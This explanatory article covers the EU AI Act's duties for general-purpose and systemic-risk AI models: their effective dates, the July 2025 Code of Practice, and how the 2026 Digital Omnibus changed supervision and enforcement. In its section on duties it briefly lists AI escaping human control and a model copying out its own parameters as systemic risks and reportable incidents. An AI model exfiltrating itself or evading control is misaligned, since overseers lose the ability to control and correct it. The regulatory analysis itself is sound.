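# When the EU AI Act's rules on systemic-risk AI models take effect, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

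## Which rules apply to the most capable AI models, and from what date?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it covers finished products and their uses, but Chapter V puts duties on the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and adds further duties for the most capable models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus), which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but, as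 the law firm Steptoe notes, did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

### Models, systems and systemic risk

The Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other developers can build it into many products. An AI system is a usable product built on one or more models, such as a chatbot built on a language model. A provider is a company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. A company that builds a chatbot on its own model is the provider of both and must meet both sets of duties.

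The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are often confused with models with systemic risk. A high-risk AI system is one used in a listed sensitive area, such as recruitment, or as a safety component of a regulated product. A model with systemic risk is a GPAI model capable enough, under the Act's definition, to cause large-scale harm.

The legal definition of a GPAI model contains no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) supplied one. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold is only indicative, and a model trained with 10^24 operations does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech. The guidelines do not bind providers,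 because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Under Article 51, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, a GPAI model can be classed as having systemic risk in two ways. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced GPAI models. The law itself presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the ordinary GPAI threshold. The second is by Commission designation. The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it.

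Towards the 10^25 threshold, the provider must count the computation spent on generating private synthetic training data, including data it discarded. If it generated 100 samples and kept the best ten, all 100 count. It does not have to count safety testing or the training of a larger "parent" model from which it distilled the new one. A small model distilled from a very large one could therefore be highly capable but stay under the threshold, and it would have to be designated for the systemic-risk rules to apply.

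The level of capability that counts as "most advanced" should rise as models improve, because the Commission does not treat it as fixed. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations may argue that the model should not be classed as posing systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof and must meet all the duties while the Commission considers its case. Safeguards do not help that case, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties.

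### The duties

Articles 52 to 55 set out what the provider of a model with systemic risk must do.

- Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of knowing that it will. Because developers allocate computing power before a large training run, the Commission expects an estimate before the run starts. As the law firm Freshfields points out, notification may fall due before training ends.
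- Article 53 applies to every GPAI model. The provider keeps technical documentation for the authorities, gives information to companies that build on the model, adopts a copyright policy, and publishes a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models escape the first two of these, unless the model carries systemic risk.
- Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before marketing the model.
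- Article 55 holds the duties specific to systemic risk. The provider evaluates the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assesses and mitigates systemic risks, reports serious incidents without undue delay, and protects both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Systemic risks include cyberattacks, incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights and AI that escapes human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the guidelines' interpretation, reportable incidents include the theft of a model's parameters and cases where a model copies its own parameters out.

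Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout the model's life, not just before launch. They must also do fuller checks at intervals and before important decisions.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model and mitigate risk but does not specify how much evaluation is enough. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, supplies the detail. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025 (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*). Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53 and concern all providers of GPAI models. The third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only models with systemic risk.

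The Code is voluntary and has modest legal effect. The Commission and the member states confirmed it as an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). A signatory may rely on it until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following such a standard gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance, which following the Code does not. The Act originally let the Commission give a code general validity across the EU by a formal act, but the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed that power, partly because such codes have "limited legal effect".

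A signatory gets a simpler relationship with its supervisor, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees GPAI models. The Commission concentrates on whether the company follows the Code, and may count the company's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that hasn't signed has the same duties but must show by its own means how it meets them, for example by comparing its measures with the Code's one by one. The Commission has warned such companies to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

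Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code. Meta did not sign any of it. xAI, which develops the Grok models (Soares calls it X, after its social network), signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

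### Where the three dates come from

Article 113 sets a general application date of 2 August 2026 for the Act, with exceptions (amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). Point (b) brings several parts forward to 2 August 2025, including Chapter V, which contains the duties just described, and Chapter XII, on penalties, "with the exception of Article 101". Article 101 covers fines for providers of GPAI models, so it applies from 2 August 2026.

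The Commission's other powers (to demand information, evaluate a model and require changes) are in Chapter IX. Point (b) does not list that chapter, so these powers also began on 2 August 2026. *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), a note from the law firm DLA Piper published on Technology's Legal Edge, accordingly describes the postponement of fines as aligning them with the enforcement powers. Article 52, however, is in Chapter V, so the Commission could designate a model as carrying systemic risk, or reject a provider's arguments against that status, from 2 August 2025.

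Article 111(3) requires providers of general-purpose AI models marketed before 2 August 2025 to "take the necessary steps in order to comply" by 2 August 2027.

Three invented models, each trained with more than 10^25 operations, show how the dates combine.

| Model | First marketed in the EU | When the duties bind | When the Commission can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2025 | By 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2027 |
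| B | September 2025 | From marketing, with notification earlier | From 2 August 2026 |
| C | September 2026 | From marketing, with notification earlier | From the day of marketing |

The Commission has had full powers since August 2026, but it has no overdue duty to enforce against Model A's provider. Model B was on the market for about eleven months while its provider's duties were binding but nobody could enforce them. Its provider should also have contacted the Commission before launch, because the guidelines told companies already training or planning such a model on 2 August 2025 to notify the Commission within two weeks of that date. Model C's provider would have had to notify the Commission at the planning stage, months before September 2026.

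The relevant date is when a model was first supplied in the EU. A model launched in the United States in July 2025 and in Europe that September counts as a September model. The Commission defines marketing broadly, to include providing a model through a programming interface, as a download or within a chatbot, and even using it only internally if that use is essential to a service the company provides to others. The American law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR) advises providers to establish which of their models fall within the transition period and to record their reasoning.

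### Older models, and modified ones

The Commission requires less of providers of older models, even after the deadline. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a provider does not have to retrain a model or make it unlearn material if it cannot do so for past actions, if information about the training data no longer exists, or if recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider's copyright policy and training summary must disclose and justify any such gaps. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found the final guidelines more explicit than the earlier draft about what providers of older models do and do not have to do.

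Developers usually fine-tune or extend a model after release and sell the result under a new version number, which makes it harder to tell when it stops counting as an older model. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training, and counts all later work by the same provider as part of that lifecycle. The guidelines also state that the 2027 deadline covers older models throughout their lifecycle. Together, these positions mean that a provider could pre-train a model in 2024, put it on the market in March 2025, improve it substantially in 2026, and still have until August 2027 to comply.

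A company that modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose model A took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. An outside company that spends more than 10^25 operations on modifying it, and markets the result in November 2025, has a new model with systemic risk and must meet the Article 55 duties immediately. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) charts this case, with different starting dates for a "legacy" Model A and a Model B. If model A's own provider made the same modification, the guidelines would treat the result as model A.

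That outcome is odd because the risk does not depend on who did the additional training. The Commission justifies the one-third rule on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of a large modification by someone else, but can be expected to keep assessing its own modifications. This reasoning works well when the provider already has a duty to assess the model, but during the transition for older models that duty does not yet apply. The Commission says it will judge cases individually, and it could decide that a second very large training run creates a new model, but the guidelines contain no numerical threshold for a provider's changes to its own models.

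The 2027 date matters fairly little for the most advanced models, because leading developers replace their best models within months. By August 2027 a model from March 2025 will be more than two years old, and any successor with its own pre-training run that reached the EU market after 2 August 2025 has been subject to the rules from its first day there. A provider that withdraws the older model before the deadline may never have to document it. A provider that keeps selling it might still escape the heavier duties, because the wording of Article 111 seems to allow notification to wait until 2027 too, and the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A 2025 model would look ordinary by then, but its provider would still have to rebut the presumption based on computing power.

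The date matters more for models that stay in use. Businesses keep products running on old versions, and nobody can recall open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) from the computers that already hold them. The date also matters to copyright holders, because a training summary for an older model may not appear until August 2027. The lifecycle rule extends the date's effect when a company keeps building on a base model it first marketed before August 2025.

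### Can the Commission fine conduct from the first year?

The Act does not specify whether the Commission can now fine Model B's provider for any breach during the model's eleven months without enforcement, such as one in January 2026.

The Commission accepts in the guidelines that it could take no enforcement action before 2 August 2026, but insists that the duties already applied. It repeats this in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which describes the year before that date as a period in which providers "must comply". The guidelines add that from 2 August 2026 the Commission will use fines against providers who are "not fully compliant on that date". That wording clearly covers a breach that was still continuing. If model B's provider had never published a training summary, it was in breach on 2 August 2026, and the Commission could fine it without applying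 its powers retroactively.

The phrase "on that date" suggests that the Commission would not pursue a breach that ended before August 2026, but the Commission has not ruled out a fine. For example, a provider might have notified the Commission three months late, in late 2025, and had everything in order by the following summer. If a breach began before that date and continued after it, it is also unclear whether the earlier months count towards its duration. The European Commission's published version of *Article 101*, the provision on fines, requires it to consider the "nature, gravity and duration of the infringement" but does not settle this question.

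There are reasonable arguments for and against fining breaches from the first year, August 2025 to August 2026. The duties were law from August 2025, so a fine would not punish anyone for conduct that was lawful at the time. But the Act deliberately withheld fines for a year, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. EU courts have also considered this principle in cases about competition fines. The argument against a fine looks stronger if the breach was over by August 2026. WSGR's lawyers say that the duties applied in the first year but there were no powers to enforce them, and take no position on fines for that year.

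In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promised that if signatories of the Code did not implement every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat them during the first year as acting in good faith rather than as having broken the Code. This promise does not give signatories immunity, and it does not cover companies that never signed. Whether a provider can be fined for that year will remain unsettled until the Commission tries to impose such a fine and the provider challenges it before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

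## Why did the Commission reopen the AI Act, and would the systemic-risk rules be delayed too?

The Commission reopened the AI Act because the technical standards and national authorities needed for the high-risk rules were running late. Some companies had also asked it to postpone the duties on GPAI models. It refused in July 2025, and its proposed amendments that November left the dates of those duties unchanged. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, postponed them.

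### The 2025 campaign for a pause

On 3 July 2025, a month before the GPAI duties took effect, the heads of more than 40 European companies published a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". They included the chief executives of ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, a French developer of language models that would itself be subject to the GPAI rules. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that they wanted to pause both the high-risk rules, then due in August 2026, and the GPAI rules. In a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, they complained that the GPAI duties were weeks away and the Commission had still not released the Code of Practice. Google and several other companies asked only for a grace period to comply with the Code.

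Only the companies' letter clearly asked for a delay to the GPAI rules. It is harder to tell which rules governments wanted delayed. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) reports that several EU countries pressed for a temporary pause, but does not separate the GPAI rules from the high-risk ones. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the rules "confusing" (TechDefused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act*). The evidence on the US administration is even weaker. China Daily reported that the US government had lobbied for a delay to the Act, also without distinguishing between the two sets of rules. Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive" EU regulation that February, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*, but this was general criticism, not a request for a pause.

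The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier answered on 4 July, telling reporters that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", and that the dates for the GPAI duties (August 2025) and the high-risk duties (August 2026) were legal deadlines. In the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), however, Regnier also said that the Commission could discuss when signatories would start to apply the Code, and mentioned a simplification "omnibus" due later in the year. The Commission later promised leniency towards signatories in the first year, which came close to the grace period that Google had wanted.

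Reporters also asked about the technical standards, which were not expected until summer 2026. Regnier said they mattered mainly for the high-risk rules. The Commission had already said in June that it was open to a pause if compliance tools were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). In September a Commission director, Yvo Volman, ruled out an "overall moratorium" (Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025)), which left room for a partial one. By then the Commission had published the Code, which removed the companies' main argument for delaying the GPAI rules, but the high-risk standards were still missing.

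### What the Commission proposed in November

The Commission published its proposal, COM(2025) 836, on 19 November 2025. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explained that standards for high-risk systems were late, and that member states had been slow to appoint the authorities and testing bodies that would check those systems. It warned that applying the rules on time would raise costs for businesses and public bodies. The Commission was responsible for part of the delay because it was still preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

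It therefore proposed to tie the start date to a formal Commission decision that adequate standards or other support were available. The rules would apply six months after that decision to systems in the listed sensitive areas and twelve months after it to systems in regulated products. Even without a decision, they would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively at the latest. A decision on 1 March 2027, for example, would have started the rules for recruitment software on 1 September 2027. A decision on 1 October 2027 would not have changed the date for that software, because the six months would have ended after the December cut-off.

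The Commission did not propose a similar delay for GPAI models, whose duties it described as "already applicable". The only change it proposed to the chapter on those models was to remove its own power to give a code of practice general validity. It did propose giving providers of existing generative AI systems six more months, until February 2027, to start marking output as machine-made. Many of these companies also provide GPAI models, but the extension concerned only their duties as system providers.

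The Commission proposed a larger role for the AI Office. The Office would become the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying GPAI model. It would also supervise AI systems within the very large online platforms and search engines covered by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. The Commission argued that companies would deal with one regulator instead of many, and that the Office could use what it learned about a model when examining products built on it. The Commission estimated that the new tasks, including a test environment for new systems, would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff. It could move 15 from other work and would have to find 38 more.

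### From proposal to law

In their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities supported simplification but were concerned about postponing the core high-risk rules (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The EDPB is the board of national authorities, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. They also wanted a clear limit on the AI Office's new role, so that it would not overlap with the supervision of AI used by EU institutions.

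Governments disliked the conditional date, and the Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), circulated on 12 February, replaced it with fixed start dates, using the Commission's two cut-off dates. Companies would know when to be ready, but the rules could no longer start sooner if the standards were available early. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had asked for the same fixed dates, according to Niestadt's European Parliament research briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The February text also removed critical infrastructure systems from the AI Office's proposed remit. In its negotiating position of 13 March, the Council wanted national authorities to keep some further areas, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions.

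Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. It backed the same fixed dates, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and wanted lighter AI Act duties for products that sectoral laws already regulate, such as medical devices and toys. That spring, some industry lobbyists were still asking for a pause that covered GPAI models, but neither institution's position included one.

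Final negotiations began on 28 April and ended after 12 hours without a deal, because some countries and lawmakers insisted on exempting industries already covered by product-safety law (Foo (2026), in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*). Everyone involved already agreed on the delay itself, as the legal publisher Conventus Law points out. But unless a law was in force by 2 August, the original date would stand for systems in the listed areas, according to *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The Dutch lawmaker Kim van Sparrentak said that European companies which "did their homework" now faced "regulatory chaos". Providers of GPAI models did not face this uncertainty, because their dates were the same with or without a deal.

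Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after another nine hours of talks. They limited the main product exemption to machinery, much less than Parliament had sought. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, called the changes positive but "minor steps" in IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Parliament approved the text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it at the end of the month. After publication in the EU's Official Journal, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply.

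### Simplification or deregulation?

Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not sensibly comply with rules whose technical details did not yet exist, so SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the dates tied to the standards. The argument is persuasive for duties that need a technical benchmark, such as testing a system's robustness. It is weaker for transparency duties, as the data-protection authorities argued. Small firms that answered the Commission's consultation mostly asked for guidance and practical tools rather than changes to the law.

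They also argued that the Act cost too much. The Commission estimated that its amendments could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. According to Niestadt, more than half of that would come from dropping companies' duty to train their staff in AI, and between €68 million and €204 million from delaying the high-risk rules. Critics replied that clear rules help companies sell AI by increasing public trust. Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, whom Niestadt cites, describe the Act as setting "guardrails, not barriers". The European Digital SME Alliance welcomed the proposal but doubted that simplification alone would make Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

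The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the Omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights", and the consumer organisation BEUC said that it went far beyond targeted changes. The Commission replied that it was not changing which systems the Act covered or what the Act required of them. That is broadly right about the high-risk requirements, but it understates the effect of the delay. Under the Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* points out that the proposal moved the cut-off for this exemption from August 2026 to December 2027. A recruitment tool launched in early 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years after the rules start.

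The critics had their clearest success on registration. The Commission wanted to no longer require companies to register systems in sensitive areas if they had themselves concluded that the systems were not high-risk. It argued that such systems posed little risk and that companies would still have to document their reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. The EDPB and EDPS objected that the change would encourage companies to claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny. Both the Council and Parliament restored a simplified duty to register.

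The Commission also had to defend its decision not to carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no alternative policies worth comparing. The second claim is hard to accept, because the Council and Parliament later replaced the conditional date with a fixed one, which was an obvious alternative.

### Did the proposal weaken oversight of systemic-risk models?

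The Commission's proposal did not directly change when providers of GPAI models had to comply or when the Commission could fine them. Its proposed changes to Article 113 postponed only the high-risk rules, and its changes to Article 111 left the 2027 deadline for older GPAI models as it was. Parliament's two lead negotiators described the Omnibus differently. Arba Kokalari said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while Michael McNamara spoke of "preserving the AI Act's architecture", which was the accurate description for GPAI models (European Parliament's *AI Act*).

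It could still affect oversight indirectly. In July 2025 Regnier said of the Act's legal deadlines that there was "very little we can do about it", but four and a half months later the Commission proposed to move one. Companies with older models could reasonably wonder whether the August 2027 deadline was any firmer. They could also make the argument about late standards, because GPAI models have no harmonised standard either, though it would be weaker in their case because the Code already gives them a detailed way to show compliance. Reopening a law also allows changes that nobody planned at the start. During the negotiations, negotiators added a ban on apps that create fake nude images and an exemption for machinery to the Omnibus, and they could have added an amendment on GPAI models too.

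The AI Office's workload was a more immediate concern. The Commission acknowledged that the Office's staff were already fully occupied with implementing the Act, but it planned to build up the new teams in 2026 and 2027, just as enforcement against GPAI providers was starting. If recruitment fell behind, the Office would have to move staff away from supervising models or neglect its new tasks. Delaying the high-risk rules eased this problem, because most of the new work on high-risk systems would not arrive until December 2027. The wider remit could also improve oversight of models, since the same office would see how a model behaved in the provider's own products.

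The delay also left weaker duties on companies that build on the models. Suppose a company uses another provider's language model to rank job applicants. Under the original timetable, it would have had to meet the high-risk requirements on data quality, human oversight and documentation from August 2026, but the Omnibus gave it another 16 months. The model's provider still had to assess and reduce systemic risks during that time. The delay removed little protection against dangers such as help with biological weapons, because the high-risk rules mostly concern particular uses of AI. It removed more protection against discrimination and other harm to fundamental rights, which often depend on how a company uses a model and which the model's provider may be unable to see.

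## What did the final Omnibus change for the oversight of these models?

The Omnibus left the rules on the models themselves almost unchanged, but it changed who supervises the products that developers build on their own models. The AI Office now supervises most of these products alone, with powers that include inspecting company premises and imposing daily penalties.

### What stayed the same, and which dates moved

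*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) makes 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act. None of them changes Articles 51 to 55, which define systemic risk and set out providers' duties, or Articles 88 to 94, which contain the Commission's enforcement powers over models. In Article 111, the regulation rewrites the second paragraph, on older high-risk systems, and adds a fourth, on older generative systems. The third paragraph, which sets an August 2027 deadline for older GPAI models, is unchanged. Article 101, on fines for model providers, is also unchanged, since it has none of the labels that mark amended passages in the Commission's consolidated version of the Act.

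The Commission also kept its power to change the 10^25 threshold without another omnibus. It can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that either Parliament or the Council can block.

Two amendments elsewhere in the Act affect model providers. Article 4a lets them process sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give them. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. That should help companies that build on other firms' models, but only once the high-risk rules start to apply.

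All the dates that moved concern AI systems.

| Rule | Original date | Date under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed sensitive areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems marketed before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | None (new rules) | 2 December 2026 |

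The marking duty and the two bans already matter to large model developers, because most of them also run a chatbot or an image generator. A provider breaks the bans if it markets a system intended to generate such material. It also breaks them if the system's design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. The recitals, the law's introductory explanations, mention refusal training and output filters as possible safeguards.

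### Who supervises a developer's own products?

The original Article 75 gave the AI Office "powers to monitor and supervise" an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its general-purpose AI model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* reproduces that wording, which did not expressly exclude national authorities. The final Omnibus makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems. It also applies when one company develops the model and another in the same group develops the system, so a developer cannot change its supervisor by moving its chatbot into a subsidiary.

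The AI Office is also the only supervisor of AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, regardless of who developed the model.

If a company develops a model and runs a chatbot on it, the AI Office supervises both. If an unrelated accountancy firm uses the chatbot, a national authority supervises that use, because the AI Office's exclusive role covers users of a system only if they are also its provider or belong to the provider's group.

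If a second company licenses the same model and builds a recruitment tool on it, a national authority supervises the tool, while the Commission still supervises the model. The AI Office would supervise the tool instead if the second company belonged to the developer's group, or if the tool were part of a very large platform. It would probably also do so if the second company retrained the model enough to become the provider of a new one under the Commission's one-third rule, since that company would then have developed both the model and the tool.

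National authorities keep four kinds of system even when the same company or group developed the model:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery;
- high-risk systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
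- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

The third exception has an oddly worded condition that refers to Article 74(6), which concerns financial institutions, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 74 Market surveillance and control of AI systems*. Read literally, the condition would leave police and border authorities with no exception, so legislators presumably meant it to apply only to the financial institutions. None of the four exceptions applies to systems in very large platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor continues to oversee AI systems used by EU institutions.

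For platforms, recital 32 makes the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires the "first point of entry", though the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. The recital allows authorities to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so the Commission's teams cannot freely pool their evidence even though the Commission supervises both laws.

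National authorities still have some influence over systems they no longer supervise. If one has good reason to suspect a breach, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request to act. The Office must reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why not. In a paragraph that the Omnibus left in place, the European Commission's *Article 75* also lets a national authority ask the Office for help if it is investigating another firm's high-risk system and cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model. The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

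According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the AI Office's new role began on 2 August 2026. For now, it has fairly few rules to enforce against AI systems, covering prohibited practices, transparency and staff training. In slides published in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission told governments in December 2025 that no system counts as high-risk until the high-risk chapter applies. The Office's responsibilities for high-risk systems, such as receiving reports of serious incidents, will therefore have little practical effect before December 2027.

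### Articles 75a to 75d

The final Omnibus sets out most of the Commission's enforcement powers over AI systems in four new articles. The Commission had planned to specify these powers later, in an implementing act (detailed rules it adopts under an existing law).

Under Article 75a, the AI Office can gather evidence on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can do this even before it opens a formal investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, it must not give false or misleading information. It must comply with a formal decision, though it can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice.

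The Office can also order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and preserve relevant data. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the coercive measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review the need for the inspection or demand the Office's file.

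These powers of entry apply only to premises in the EU. Many leading developers do most of their technical work in the United States, where the Office would have to rely on remote inspections and compulsory requests.

A company under investigation can offer commitments to fix the problem. Article 75b lets the AI Office make them binding and close the case, much as the Commission does in competition law. The Office can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if it gave incomplete or misleading information.

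If the case continues, Article 75c requires the Office to send the company preliminary findings before it formally establishes a breach. The findings must explain what the Office is considering doing or thinks the company should do. The final decision can order the company to comply within a set period and can include a fine.

DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act* summarises the maximum fines set by Article 99: €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. For large companies, the higher figure applies. The AI Office can impose middle-tier fines for breaches of any applicable provision, including those that Article 99 does not list.

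It can also impose daily penalties to make a company answer a compulsory request, admit inspectors, keep a binding commitment or obey a decision. The law caps these penalties, for each day of delay, at "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", based on the previous financial year. The sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover, although the wording could literally allow 5% of annual turnover every day, which would use up a year's revenue in 20 days. On the sensible reading, the cap for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion is about €1.4 million a day. At the maximum rate, the total would pass a fine of 3% of annual turnover after 219 days, whatever the company's size.

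The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase fines and daily penalties. The AI Office normally has five years from the end of a breach to act on it. Article 75d gives companies access to the case file, with exceptions for confidential material and the authorities' internal documents. It also requires the Office to publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and penalties, naming the companies involved.

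The powers in these articles cover systems, so the Office can't use them to enforce the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. A developer that refuses to answer a compulsory question about its chatbot risks a charge that grows every day. If it withholds information about the underlying model, Article 101 provides only for a fine, even though the Act's duties on the gravest dangers apply to models. (Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" but doesn't give the Commission the power to impose one.)

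Investigating a chatbot could still help the Office supervise the model behind it. Article 75a restricts the use of the information collected to the purposes of the AI Act, which include the rules on models. The wording therefore seems to let the Office use evidence about a chatbot in a case about its model, provided it was genuinely investigating the chatbot when it collected the evidence. A company might well contest this in court.

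### Codes of practice without formal approval

The Omnibus makes one change to the chapter on GPAI models, in Article 56(6) on codes of practice. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows the old and new versions. Previously, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, jointly assessed whether a code covered providers' duties, and the Commission could then approve the code by implementing act. The Omnibus removed that approval power. The Commission now makes the assessment itself, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

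Recital 41 says the EU should set uniform conditions by implementing act only where strictly necessary. Formal approval of codes did not meet that test because codes do not give companies a legal presumption of compliance. The reasoning is consistent, but the change reduces the influence of national governments. The Act defines the AI Office as part of the Commission, so in practice the Board has gone from joint assessor to adviser. Governments have also lost the committee vote they would have had on a proposal to approve a code.

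The change makes little immediate difference to companies that signed the 2025 Code of Practice, because the Commission had already found that Code adequate and had never given it general validity. Under the recital, providers should be able to rely on codes that pass the new assessment. Signatories therefore need to watch the published assessment. The Commission must keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives, and if it found that the Code no longer covered the duties properly, signatories would have much weaker grounds for relying on it. Although the Commission can no longer give a code general validity, Article 56(9) still lets it replace an inadequate code with binding common rules through an implementing act.

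Article 55(2) still requires providers of models with systemic risk to show other means of compliance if they do not follow an "approved code of practice", although the procedure for approving codes no longer exists. A court would probably treat a positive assessment as enough, because the same article separately allows providers to rely on codes of practice and does not mention approval there. The recital cites Article 54(2) as a basis for relying on codes, but that provision is about providers' representatives in the EU, and the drafters almost certainly meant Article 55(2).

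### A promise of adequate resources

The Omnibus also added Article 64(3), under which the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" to enforce the Act. Recital 29 adds that these should include enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither sets a budget or a number of posts, and both are "without prejudice" to the EU's budgetary procedure, in which Parliament and the Council decide how much money the Commission gets. The Office can cite Article 64(3) in budget negotiations, but the article does not guarantee any funding.

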